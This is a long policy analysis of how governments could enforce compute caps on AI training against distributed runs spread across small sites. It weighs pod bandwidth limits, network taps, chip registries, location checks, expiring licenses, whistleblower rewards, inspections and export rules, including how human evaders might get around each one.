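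At 1 Mbps, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest allowing the fast setting briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. An evader could use the same window to exchange a full set of uncompressed updates, which takes about 16 seconds at 400 Gbps. That alone would not help much, because about 28,000 training steps fit into two days, more than 50 times the 500 between exchanges in DiLoCo's main experiments. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a server trusted by the inspectors check each model and pass it to the pod. Loading a model is also easier to distinguish from training because the data moves only one way.

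Splitting the model between pods is harder to rule out, because activations are much smaller than a full set of gradients. In Scher and Thiergart's test case, a developer claims to be running inference on 128 pods but is training one very deep model, with a few layers in each pod. If the activations for each token are 5,000 16-bit numbers, a 125 KB/s link can pass 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the activations 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

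That comparison overstates the slowdown, since the imagined model is far larger than Llama and would process fewer tokens per second on any network. If a layer's parameters grow with the square of its width, the model would have nearly 5 trillion parameters, and the same chips could train it at about 220,000 tokens per second with no limit in place. The limit would then slow training about 180-fold. That is still prohibitive, but the slowdown would shrink if activations became much more compressible, and Scher and Thiergart mention sparser models as one way that could happen.

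### The 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real chips in a project that Scher supervised. They rented two servers, each with two of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and joined them with a 100 Gbps cable. A small program on each server reported its traffic every 15 seconds to a database, which raised an alert when the traffic passed a threshold.

Ordinary training of two language models sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart had worried that a limit might rule out generating images or video, but both stayed under the proposed ceiling of 1 MB/s. Image generation came close, peaking at about 700 KB/s, and video needed less because each clip takes much more computing.

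The pair then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo. Each server trained an 8-billion-parameter model alone for 500 steps before exchanging updates, which cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. But each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, far above anything in the inference tests, and triggered the alert for sustained bursts above 1 MB/s.

This version of the attack was easy to detect because the servers did not compress their updates or spread them out over time. One update for this model is 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The compression used for Covenant-72B would cut it to about 220 MB, which a server could send at a steady 0.5 MB/s in about seven minutes. That rate would not trigger the burst alert. The prototype's other alert, for more than 2 GB in an hour, would allow nine such exchanges an hour. Kryś and colleagues also expect that operators could hide the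 pattern by exchanging updates less often.

The prototype has other limitations, most of which Sarbakysh and Moskvin list themselves:

- Four chips say little about a data center with thousands. The models were small, and the pair did not test research experiments, which take up a large share of the chips at AI companies.
- The inspected party runs the monitoring software on its own machines, so it can simply report false numbers. The pair call this version "trivially spoofable".
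- The program watched only the main network connection and the links inside each server, and a data center has other channels.
- They did not test reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference, or LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and so sends much smaller updates.

A limiter that physically restricts traffic would fix the problem of false reports if both sides trust the device, but it would not fix the last problem. A 128-chip pod could also do much further training without sending any data out. At 40% of its full 8-bit speed, it would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^23 FLOP for existing models in about 11 days.

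### Random routing and network taps

According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering company Amodo has used a programmable network processor, called a DPU, to build a bandwidth limiter for individual trays of chips.

The company's *Network Traffic Hashing* covers a more intrusive method, the network tap, which copies everything that crosses a cable so that an attached device can record a short fingerprint of each packet. Inspectors can later repeat some of the declared work on other machines and check that the fingerprints match. A 32-core server kept up with a 400 Gbps cable when the packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, so a data center would need roughly one server per cable. A DPU managed only about 162 Gbps. An interconnect limit would make tapping much cheaper, because a 1 Gbps link carries 1/400 as much traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya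 still considers the large-scale manufacture of secure taps an open question and recommends starting with a demonstration on inference alone.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) describes a design that the company has not yet built. Each pod is one rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which Lucid considers enough to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters, its estimate of the size of a leading model today. Each pod may exchange up to 1 Gbps with the outside in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router sends each request to a random pod, and pods cannot contact each other directly. A model's web searches and other tools would have to run outside the pods, which Lucid calls the most burdensome requirement for developers.

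The design aims to stop anyone from training a model ten times larger than today's. Training such a model takes about 480 TB of memory, or 36 racks, so an evader has to split each copy across racks and pass activations between them at each step. The router delivers those activations to a random rack, and only one in 36 holds the layers that come next. Lucid estimates that the run would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as it would without the limit.

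An AI research tool produced that estimate, and at least one of its inputs looks too high. Lucid puts the rack's 8-bit speed at 720 quadrillion operations per second, while Rahman's hardware list implies about 324. Slower chips lose less by waiting, so the penalty would be closer to 160-fold. Lucid describes a larger weakness. An operator who could choose which pods share a router could group pods that hold the same part of the model, so it would not matter which pod the router picked. The penalty could then fall to 25-fold, so Lucid recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

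Lucid does not claim to stop anyone from training a model that fits in one pod, but it says the cap and the router would keep such a run from spreading efficiently to other pods. That seems wrong for DiLoCo. An outside server could average the pods' updates and send back the result, and since every pod needs the same result, the router's random choice would make little difference. By Lucid's memory figures, one rack could train a model with roughly 0.8 to 1.7 trillion parameters, several times larger than any model in Rahman's table of runs across small sites.

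### Comparing the limits

The proposed limits range from 1 Mbps to 1 Gbps, but they apply to pods of very different sizes, and a larger pod needs proportionally more bandwidth to keep working. The table therefore rescales each limit to a node with 16 H100-equivalents, the size that Rahman modeled.

| Proposal | Pod | Limit per pod | Limit scaled to 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 1 Mbps | 0.13 Mbps |
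| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, as tested | 2 A100s | 1–10 Mbps | 25–250 Mbps |
| The same limit on a full rack | 72 GB200s | 1–10 Mbps | 0.1–1 Mbps |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 1 Gbps | 98 Mbps |

In Rahman's model, a 10^25 FLOP run over 100 Mbps lines costs about three times as much as in a single cluster, while 10 Mbps lines might raise the cost 280-fold. Lucid's limit therefore allows about as much bandwidth per chip as the household connection that Rahman showed to be good enough, and it works only against models too large for a pod. The 1–10 Mbps range is generous for two A100s but very strict for a rack, so an agreement should state the limit per unit of computing power.

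Scher and Thiergart's limit is about one-eightieth of the slowest speed in Rahman's table, but their estimate of a 100-fold slowdown assumes 100 local steps between exchanges. With 500 steps, a pod needs about 21 Mbps, so a 1 Mbps limit slows the run by a factor of 21 and a 10 Mbps limit by a factor of two. The evader's model would also be worse, though nobody knows by how much at this scale. Scher and Thiergart cite good results with 500 steps for a model of 150 million parameters but worse ones at 1.1 billion, although Charles and colleagues later found that larger models tolerate infrequent exchanges better.

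An authority cannot simply lower the limit to restore the margin, because inference now needs more bandwidth than it did in 2024. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack of 72 recent chips serving a 671-billion-parameter model could handle up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At two bytes per token, the rack would need 1.4 MB/s, or about 11 Mbps, which is about 17 times Scher and Thiergart's figure for a pod. A 1 Mbps limit would hold such a rack to less than a tenth of its capacity. Lucid allows for much higher bandwidth, because pods that handle many images might take in 30 to 60 MB/s.

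So for a modern rack, the gap between what text inference needs and what DiLoCo needs with 500 local steps may be only about twofold, a long way from a factor of 1.5 million. Two things would widen it again:

- Operators can compress text. Scher and Thiergart think that a token could take up less than one bit, which would cut inference traffic more than 16-fold.
- Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Lucid assumes that a 6-trillion-parameter model uses 400 billion at a time. Training one means sending updates for all 6 trillion, so it needs about 15 times more bandwidth for the same amount of computing. An evader could avoid this by training a model that uses every parameter, but would then lose the efficiency that makes mixtures of experts attractive.

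An interconnect limit therefore needs regular revision, and the agreement should probably require operators to compress their text. A cap on each pod's total daily traffic would also help, since an evader can smooth out bursts but still has to send the data.

### Pods have to be small too

Limiting the links between pods cannot stop training inside a single pod. The table shows how long one pod, running at 40% of its full 8-bit speed, would take to reach three thresholds without exchanging data with other pods.

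| Pod | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2.5 years | 25 years | 250 years |
| 128 H100s | 114 days | 3.1 years | 31 years |
| 72 GB200s | 89 days | 2.4 years | 24 years |

Pods of 128 chips are small enough for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, which a strict bandwidth limit between pods would then mostly enforce. They are far too large for the draft agreement's ban at 10^24 FLOP, since one pod could break that rule in four months with no outside connection. An authority enforcing that cap would need pods of about 16 H100s. Their 1,280 GB of memory is enough to run Llama 3.1 405B, but only about a fifth of what Lucid's 6-trillion-parameter model needs at 8 bits per parameter.

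A strict cap therefore conflicts with letting data centers serve the largest models. The authority can allow bigger pods for inference, but it then needs another way to know what happens inside them, such as network taps or records of what each chip has done.

### Chips outside the limit

The bandwidth limit applies only to declared chips. It also gives owners a new reason to leave chips undeclared, because a chip behind a 1 Mbps link is much less useful for training a large model.

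Capped pods could help with a hidden training run. In reinforcement learning, a declared pod could generate the attempts, which are text and look like ordinary inference, while a hidden cluster trained the model on them. The hidden cluster would have to keep sending the pods an updated model. A model with 32 billion parameters takes about six days to arrive at 1 Mbps, which would slow the work badly, but less than nine minutes under Lucid's limit.

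An evader does not need the declared pods for pretraining. Rahman's cheapest run of 10^25 FLOP uses 544 chips. A company or government running a declared site with 16,000 chips could supply those chips by leaving about 3% of its stock off the register, and inspecting the site's cables would not reveal where they had gone.

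## Finding and tracking AI chips outside declared facilities

An authority that cannot slow an evader's connection has to find the chips, the payments for them or the people who look after them.

### Why track chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that an authority should track AI chips from the factory onward and use searches for secret data centers as a supplement, mainly because a dangerous site can be small. They estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 MW of capacity, so one more load of that size would not stand out. Twenty such sites could pool 100,000 chips. Searching also gets harder each year as chips become more efficient. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in late 2024, the work chips did per watt was growing about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing would need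 only 2.3 MW two years later.

Inspecting data centers would also waste effort, since more than 80% of the electricity they used at the time went to work other than AI. Inspectors checking every medium-sized data center would have to visit hundreds or thousands of sites, most of which would hold no AI chips. Some would be running classified government networks, which no country wants foreigners to see.

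Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the step that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government cannot secretly build a rival supply chain in a few years.

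Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring data centers may be enough when a government regulates its own companies, which are worse than foreign states at hiding their activities. Rahman's results weaken that exception. A company with $31 million could split a 10^25 FLOP run among 34 offices, and by Scher and Thiergart's estimate of H100 power use, each office would draw about as much power as 18 homes.

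### Hidden sites are the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations on declared chips, bringing every new chip into a declared facility, and finding existing undeclared chips. They ask how feasible each task remains as the cap falls and a violation takes fewer chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the work on declared chips and new production to stay feasible, although it will cost more as more actors become able to break the rules. In both cases the authority knows where to look and, as a last resort, can cut the power to a declared facility or halt production at the few factories that matter. A strict cap might require such drastic measures often, since even one 128-chip pod can break a cap of 10^24 FLOP. They also consider only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles and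 how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Finding hidden sites becomes unworkable first, because smaller sites look more and more like ordinary buildings. The table gives their figures for three sizes.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Data centers at least this large worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
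| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Air conditioning like that on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW. This figure comes from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the owners of the sites in Clymer's sample were not trying to hide them. If owners work hard to conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten write, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

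Electricity records have similar limits. A utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but it also sees steady loads from smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. A 0.1 MW site is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

The smallest site in the table is six times larger than Rahman's nodes, but a state would not need sites as small as those nodes. Two sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each could perform 10^26 FLOP in two years, and each site would draw a tenth of the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

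Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied an underwater training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 150 to 200 MW. They think engineers could supply the power and cooling. Repairs are the main obstacle. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had an unexpected interruption about every three hours, and technicians fix many such faults by hand. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland for two years and lost fewer than 1% of them, but nobody could repair any until the capsule came up.

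An undersea site would be hard to find once it was running. Its heat would rarely show at the surface, and underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to pick up its hum, which sounds much like that of other electrical equipment at sea. Construction is easier to spot. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables a large site needs, and commercial ships carry tracking transponders. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state could build a hidden undersea site, and that a disguised site on land would be easier. The owner of a 16-chip node has no reason to put it on the seabed, because it fits in an office.

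### Tools that do not depend on seeing the site

The remaining tools apply to chips, purchases and people. The table includes ratings from Rahman, who rates a registry and location checks as one measure and does not rate time-limited licenses or financial investigation.

| Tool | Works on chips already sold? | Against companies | Against states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Yes, once the authority finds the owner | High (with location checks) | Medium (with location checks) |
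| Location checks by signal delay | Only on chips with a secure built-in identity | See registry | See registry |
| Time-limited licenses | Only on chips with suitable firmware | Not rated | Not rated |
| Memory threshold | Yes | Medium | Medium |
| Whistleblower rewards | Yes | High | Low |
| Financial investigation | Yes | Not rated | Not rated |
| Short-notice inspections | Yes | Medium | Medium |

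### Registries and the chips nobody has traced

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Owners report their chips, and every sale, move or scrapping updates the record. Inspectors visit the reported sites and check that a random sample of the listed chips is there. They may leave cameras to check that the chips stay. Scher and Thiergart think a registry could be running in less than a year because it needs no new technology. New chips are easier to track than existing ones, since the authority can follow each one from fabrication through packaging and testing to the building where it is used.

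Rahman considers a registry especially effective against distributed training, because splitting a run requires more chips and each one is another chance of being caught. But a run can mix chip types, so an evader could add old unregistered chips to newer registered ones and exceed a cap without the authority knowing.

The old chips are the main gap. Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million AI chips held by companies and could trace 15.7 million to an owner. It attributed 1.12 million of the remainder to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Locating chips is also harder than identifying their owners, and the large data centers that Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the chips.

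A million chips is far more than an evader needs. Rahman's cheapest runs use 32 chips for 10^24 FLOP, 544 for 10^25 and about 75,000 for 10^26. To be sure that nobody had enough for one 10^25 run, an authority would have to account for 99.997% of the 20.2 million chips. To rule out a 10^26 run across small sites, it would have to account for 99.6%. A registry could plausibly get near 99.6% in a few years if governments cooperate. It will never reach 99.997%, and the cap in the draft agreement is even lower than 10^25 FLOP.

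The untraced chips are probably spread among many owners, most of whom have never thought of breaking a compute cap. An evader would have to buy up the chips without attracting notice.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the authority controls all new production, it has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. After that, the hidden stock can only shrink. At the hardware failure rate Meta reported, an evader who started with 544 chips and could not replace any would lose about 30% of them in two years, if every failure disabled a chip for good. But a treaty that slows the development of new chips also keeps old ones useful for longer, so the enforcement gap left by hidden chips may take many years to close.

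### Checking location by signal delay

A registry depends on owners telling the truth about where their chips are. Location checks would let the authority test this from a distance, and the usual method relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes it with the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge.
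2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that proves its identity.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server within 2 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 300 km away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,700 km from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server there. The chip's owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is. Timing replies to several servers in different places narrows down where the chip could be.

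The key is the weak point because anyone who extracts it can have another machine answer location checks from the approved country. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, and Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand attack by a capable government that had them in its own laboratory. They expect secure versions to take at least two years to develop, and more than a year after that to make up much of the world's stock.

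Rahman writes that if enough chips reported their locations, the authority could track down the nodes of a distributed run. That seems optimistic, because the method only places a chip within a circle hundreds of kilometers wide. It can show that a chip has left Malaysia, which is what export officials want to know, but it can't identify one office in a city or show that 16 chips are working with 16 others across town. Rahman also expects that the authority would notice if many chips stopped responding. It probably would if 75,000 did, but a few hundred could be mistaken for ordinary breakdowns.

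On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers prove to American auditors where their chips are. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million.

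The software works on the H100's generation of chips and the two after it, but only the two newer generations can prove their identity cryptographically, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The A100, which Rahman often finds to be the evader's best choice, is older than all three. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* notes that the software also cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. In a case the article describes, servers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips reportedly turned up in Shanghai. Gigabyte, which made the servers, said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia.

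### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3 the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

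The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, examines the text that the House committee passed in March. The department could choose among several mechanisms, and periodic audits at the customer's site would satisfy the requirement without any signal check. The requirement would start up to a year after enactment, compared with 180 days in the original bill, and stronger mechanisms could take about four years. Rehman's best point is that the department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which would be the beginning of a registry.

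The industry has questioned whether tracking is possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable.

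Even a strict version of the act would do little to enforce compute caps, because it concerns chips that leave the United States for places where they are not allowed. Someone evading a cap would not violate the act by keeping 544 chips in American offices, or in any country where they are allowed.

### Licenses that expire

Offline licensing, another proposal from the RAND researchers behind the fixed set, would require each chip to have an expiring license that the authority renews at intervals. A chip without a valid license would stop working. A stolen or smuggled chip would therefore be useful only for a short time, even if the authority did not know where it was.

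This would be the strongest of the tools if the world's chips had it, but Rahman says that they do not, and that nobody can add it to a chip that lacks the necessary firmware. It would therefore miss many chips that companies already own. A government whose factories make AI chips could also leave the feature out of those chips.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to bring older chips under control. Technicians would seal the chip and a small trusted processor inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years and that producing and fitting the cases would take a year. But technicians need physical access to each chip, so this would strengthen control over declared chips but not over hidden ones.

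Licensing also would not expose a laboratory with 16 chips that was secretly taking part in a larger run, because a site that small is legal under the draft agreement and would have its license renewed routinely. To catch it, the authority would have to attach conditions, such as a visit before each renewal, and would then be inspecting the small sites that the agreement meant to leave alone.

### A limit on memory as well as speed

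Rahman also found a weakness in the registration rule. The original definition of a covered chip cluster counted only computing speed, but a node's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory to the H100s' 1,280 GB. An evader could therefore train a much better model on A100s without having to register them.

In April 2026 MIRI closed this gap by extending the draft agreement to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. The change needs no new technology and applies to chips already sold. It cuts the largest model that an unregistered node can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many nodes to get a model of the same quality.

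Rahman's paper estimates that the new limit adds roughly 50% to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run, while MIRI's blog post says it "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Rahman's hardware prices give a figure between the two. The limit reduces the maximum size of an A100 node from 50 chips to 16 and its cost from about $706,000 to $226,000, so five times as many nodes would cost 1.6 times as much.

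The limit does not affect every run, because Rahman's cheapest arrangements for 10^24 FLOP, for GPT-5's level and for 10^26 already use nodes of 16 H100s, which are exactly at the limit and need not register. Breaking the draft agreement's own ban therefore still costs $1.6 million. The change affects the runs in between, whose nodes have 2,304 or 4,000 GB. For those, an evader could still train a smaller, worse model. With 300 Mbps lines, 23 nodes of 16 H100s could perform the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP for $18.6 million.

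The burden on everyone else is small. Research workstations and standard eight-chip servers, with 640 GB, are well below the limit, and rendering farms mostly use a different kind of memory. (One sentence in Rahman's paper says only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register, which contradicts the paper's own recommendation and MIRI's amended text.) The rule changes little for the newest chips. Seven of Nvidia's GB200s are just under the speed limit but just over the memory limit, so the rule lowers the number an owner could have without registering from seven to six.

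### Whistleblowers

Someone has to buy, install and repair the chips at every site, and any of those people might report the operation. A small team can run a single cluster at one secured site, but hundreds of sites need many more people. Rahman therefore thinks whistleblower rewards suit distributed training particularly well. Rewards also work immediately, regardless of which chips the evader has.

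This tool works better when more people know about the undeclared chips. If each person had, for illustration, a 1% chance per year of coming forward, the chance that at least one would do so within two years would be 18% with ten people and 98% with 200.

According to MIRI's post, an illicit network would need tens of thousands of nodes, and the evader could never be sure that everyone would stay silent. That is true of a network that large, but Rahman's biggest run has fewer than 5,000 nodes, and the 10^24 FLOP run has only two. At Meta's failure rate, the two-node run would need about 11 repairs in two years, which one trusted technician could handle. Whistleblowers are therefore a serious threat to someone who wants 10^26 FLOP from small sites, but a minor one to someone who wants 10^24.

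US securities law pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would follow that model for illegal chip exports. According to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Commerce Department would have to open a reporting website within 120 days of enactment and investigate credible reports within 60 days. Employers could not punish anyone for a lawful report. The bill still has to pass the House.

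Like the Chip Security Act, it covers smuggling but not training. Rahman proposes a parallel program for unauthorized training runs. That program would also need a reward that doesn't depend on collecting a fine, since a front company may have no money left and a foreign government will refuse to pay. Rahman gives whistleblowing a low rating against states because a program in one country can hardly reach or protect people who work on a secret project in another.

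### Following the money

Financial investigators look for chip purchases. Rahman compares buying chips in small lots to structuring bank transactions, which regulators know how to spot. An authority could audit organizations it suspects of buying chips in secret and compare sellers' records with the registry.

The history of chip smuggling suggests that large chip purchases are not always easy to detect. Rahman says they are when private companies in a market economy spend on the scale of $441 million, the cost of a run like Llama 3.1 405B's across small sites. But a Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months. The sellers typically use a shell company in a third country that imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and disappears. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the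 whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

Investigators catch some chip smugglers. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable. Charges filed after the chips arrive still help enforce a compute cap if they lead investigators to the chips, because a training run spread across small sites takes up to two years. Small orders may go unnoticed, since 32 H100s is an ordinary purchase for a university or a startup.

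### Short-notice inspections

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China could inspect sites at random or visit a particular site that one of them suspected. There is a precedent in a nuclear arms control treaty that allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022.

Audits need to come at short notice because chips are easy to move. Rehman criticizes the Chip Security Act because its text mentions "periodic" audits, which could mean visits on a schedule the owner knows.

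Random inspections will seldom find a small node. If 34 nodes were hidden among 10,000 sites of similar size, and inspectors chose 18 sites a year at random, they would have a 12% chance of visiting at least one of the nodes in two years. Inspections are therefore most useful after a tip, a suspicious payment or a gap in the registry has led to an address.

Rahman expects that evidence from a successful visit to one node can expose the rest of the operation. MIRI concedes that an evader can make the links between nodes hard to follow, but thinks inspectors may still find them.

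Inspectors would also have to act on many sites at once. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let a training run survive the loss of some nodes, so Rahman advises against raiding sites one at a time. If inspectors shut down one of 34 offices and the others hear about it, the evader loses about 3% of the chips and knows to move the rest.

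## Which compute rules can be enforced through declared facilities alone

An authority that cannot find small sites may still be able to enforce a compute rule if the people it covers would gain little by evading it or would need thousands of chips to do so. Commentators who disagree about distributed training often have different rules in mind.

### Reporting duties on known companies

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 attach duties to large training runs. The developers of such runs are mostly well-known companies that want customers, and hiding a run would save them only some testing and paperwork. Rahman estimates that passing California's threshold on small undeclared sites takes $3.8 billion of hardware, while penalties under the California law reach $1 million, so a company that wanted to escape its duties would do better to train openly and pay the penalties.

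Concentrated ownership makes enforcement even easier. In Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that fears about distributed training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a frontier run, even one spread over many locations. A government can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up, and cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing from them. Transformer adds that secret sites would need so much new fiber between them that the construction would reveal them. This does not apply to small nodes, which can use ordinary broadband. The ownership argument does not depend on cables, and it is enough to show that a reporting duty can be enforced.

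Known companies already split training runs across several data centers. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. A reporting duty therefore has to cover the whole run, however many data centers it uses, as the EU and California laws do.

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written in the autumn of 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball calls thresholds a plausible first draft for getting a few large companies to talk to the government about safety. He objects to rules meant to catch everyone else, such as the Commerce Department's proposal that data centers check the identity of customers who train large models. Checking every customer would be too burdensome, so such a rule needs a threshold, and an evader can then split a training run into pieces small enough to stay below it. Ball thinks three or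 four pieces at different facilities might be enough.

He is right about customer checks, unless cloud companies compare their records. But he also writes that he does not worry much about leading companies hiding their runs this way. A customer who did hide its runs would be less visible and have a stronger motive than avoiding paperwork.

### Limits on renting chips to foreign users

Chinese companies have a motive to rent computing power abroad. Since October 2023 the United States has barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it was unclear whether the rule covered renting out the chips' computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, and data centers there sold computing time to customers in China.

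The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. Its limit of about 760 H100s also covers access through an intermediary and, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), remote access that someone else uses to train models for the restricted companies. Suppliers must ask about a data center's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

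A restricted company could use low-communication training to get around the limit. For example, it could rent 750 H100s from each of five unrelated cloud companies. At 40% of full 8-bit speed, each group of chips would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, and the five together would come close to 10^26. The loss of quality would be small because there would be only five copies of the model, and each group would need a connection of a few gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a data center.

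The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That description fits one operator's sites better than five competitors whose only connection is a shared customer. Even if the wording covers the competitors, the license requirement depends on what the supplier knows, which includes being aware of a high probability, and each supplier sees only a fifth of the arrangement.

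Still, this gap weakens an export rule less than it would weaken a ban. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need, so controls on chips remain useful. Matching a run of 10^27 FLOP, David Sacks's rough figure for today's leading models, would take more than 50 such rentals for a year, or about 40,000 chips, even if splitting the run caused no loss of efficiency. Better distributed methods also help companies that already have more chips. The United States wants Chinese companies to have less computing power than American ones, and it can achieve that even if the rule misses some rentals.

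These chips are in commercial data centers, so the authority does not have to search for hidden sites. It must get customers' real identities, mostly from foreign firms, and persuade competing providers to compare records.

The rule may be weaker legally than technically. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and supported a bill that would let it regulate such services. National Law Review reports that BIS now considers such rentals to have been illegal since 2023. A data center in Malaysia that relied on the earlier advice has good reason to contest that position.

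### A national cap on frontier runs

Suppose one country bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the rest of the world does not. A domestic company that evaded the cap could get ahead of competitors that obeyed it, but it would have to finish its run within about 4.5 months, Rahman's limit for a worthwhile run at today's pace of progress.

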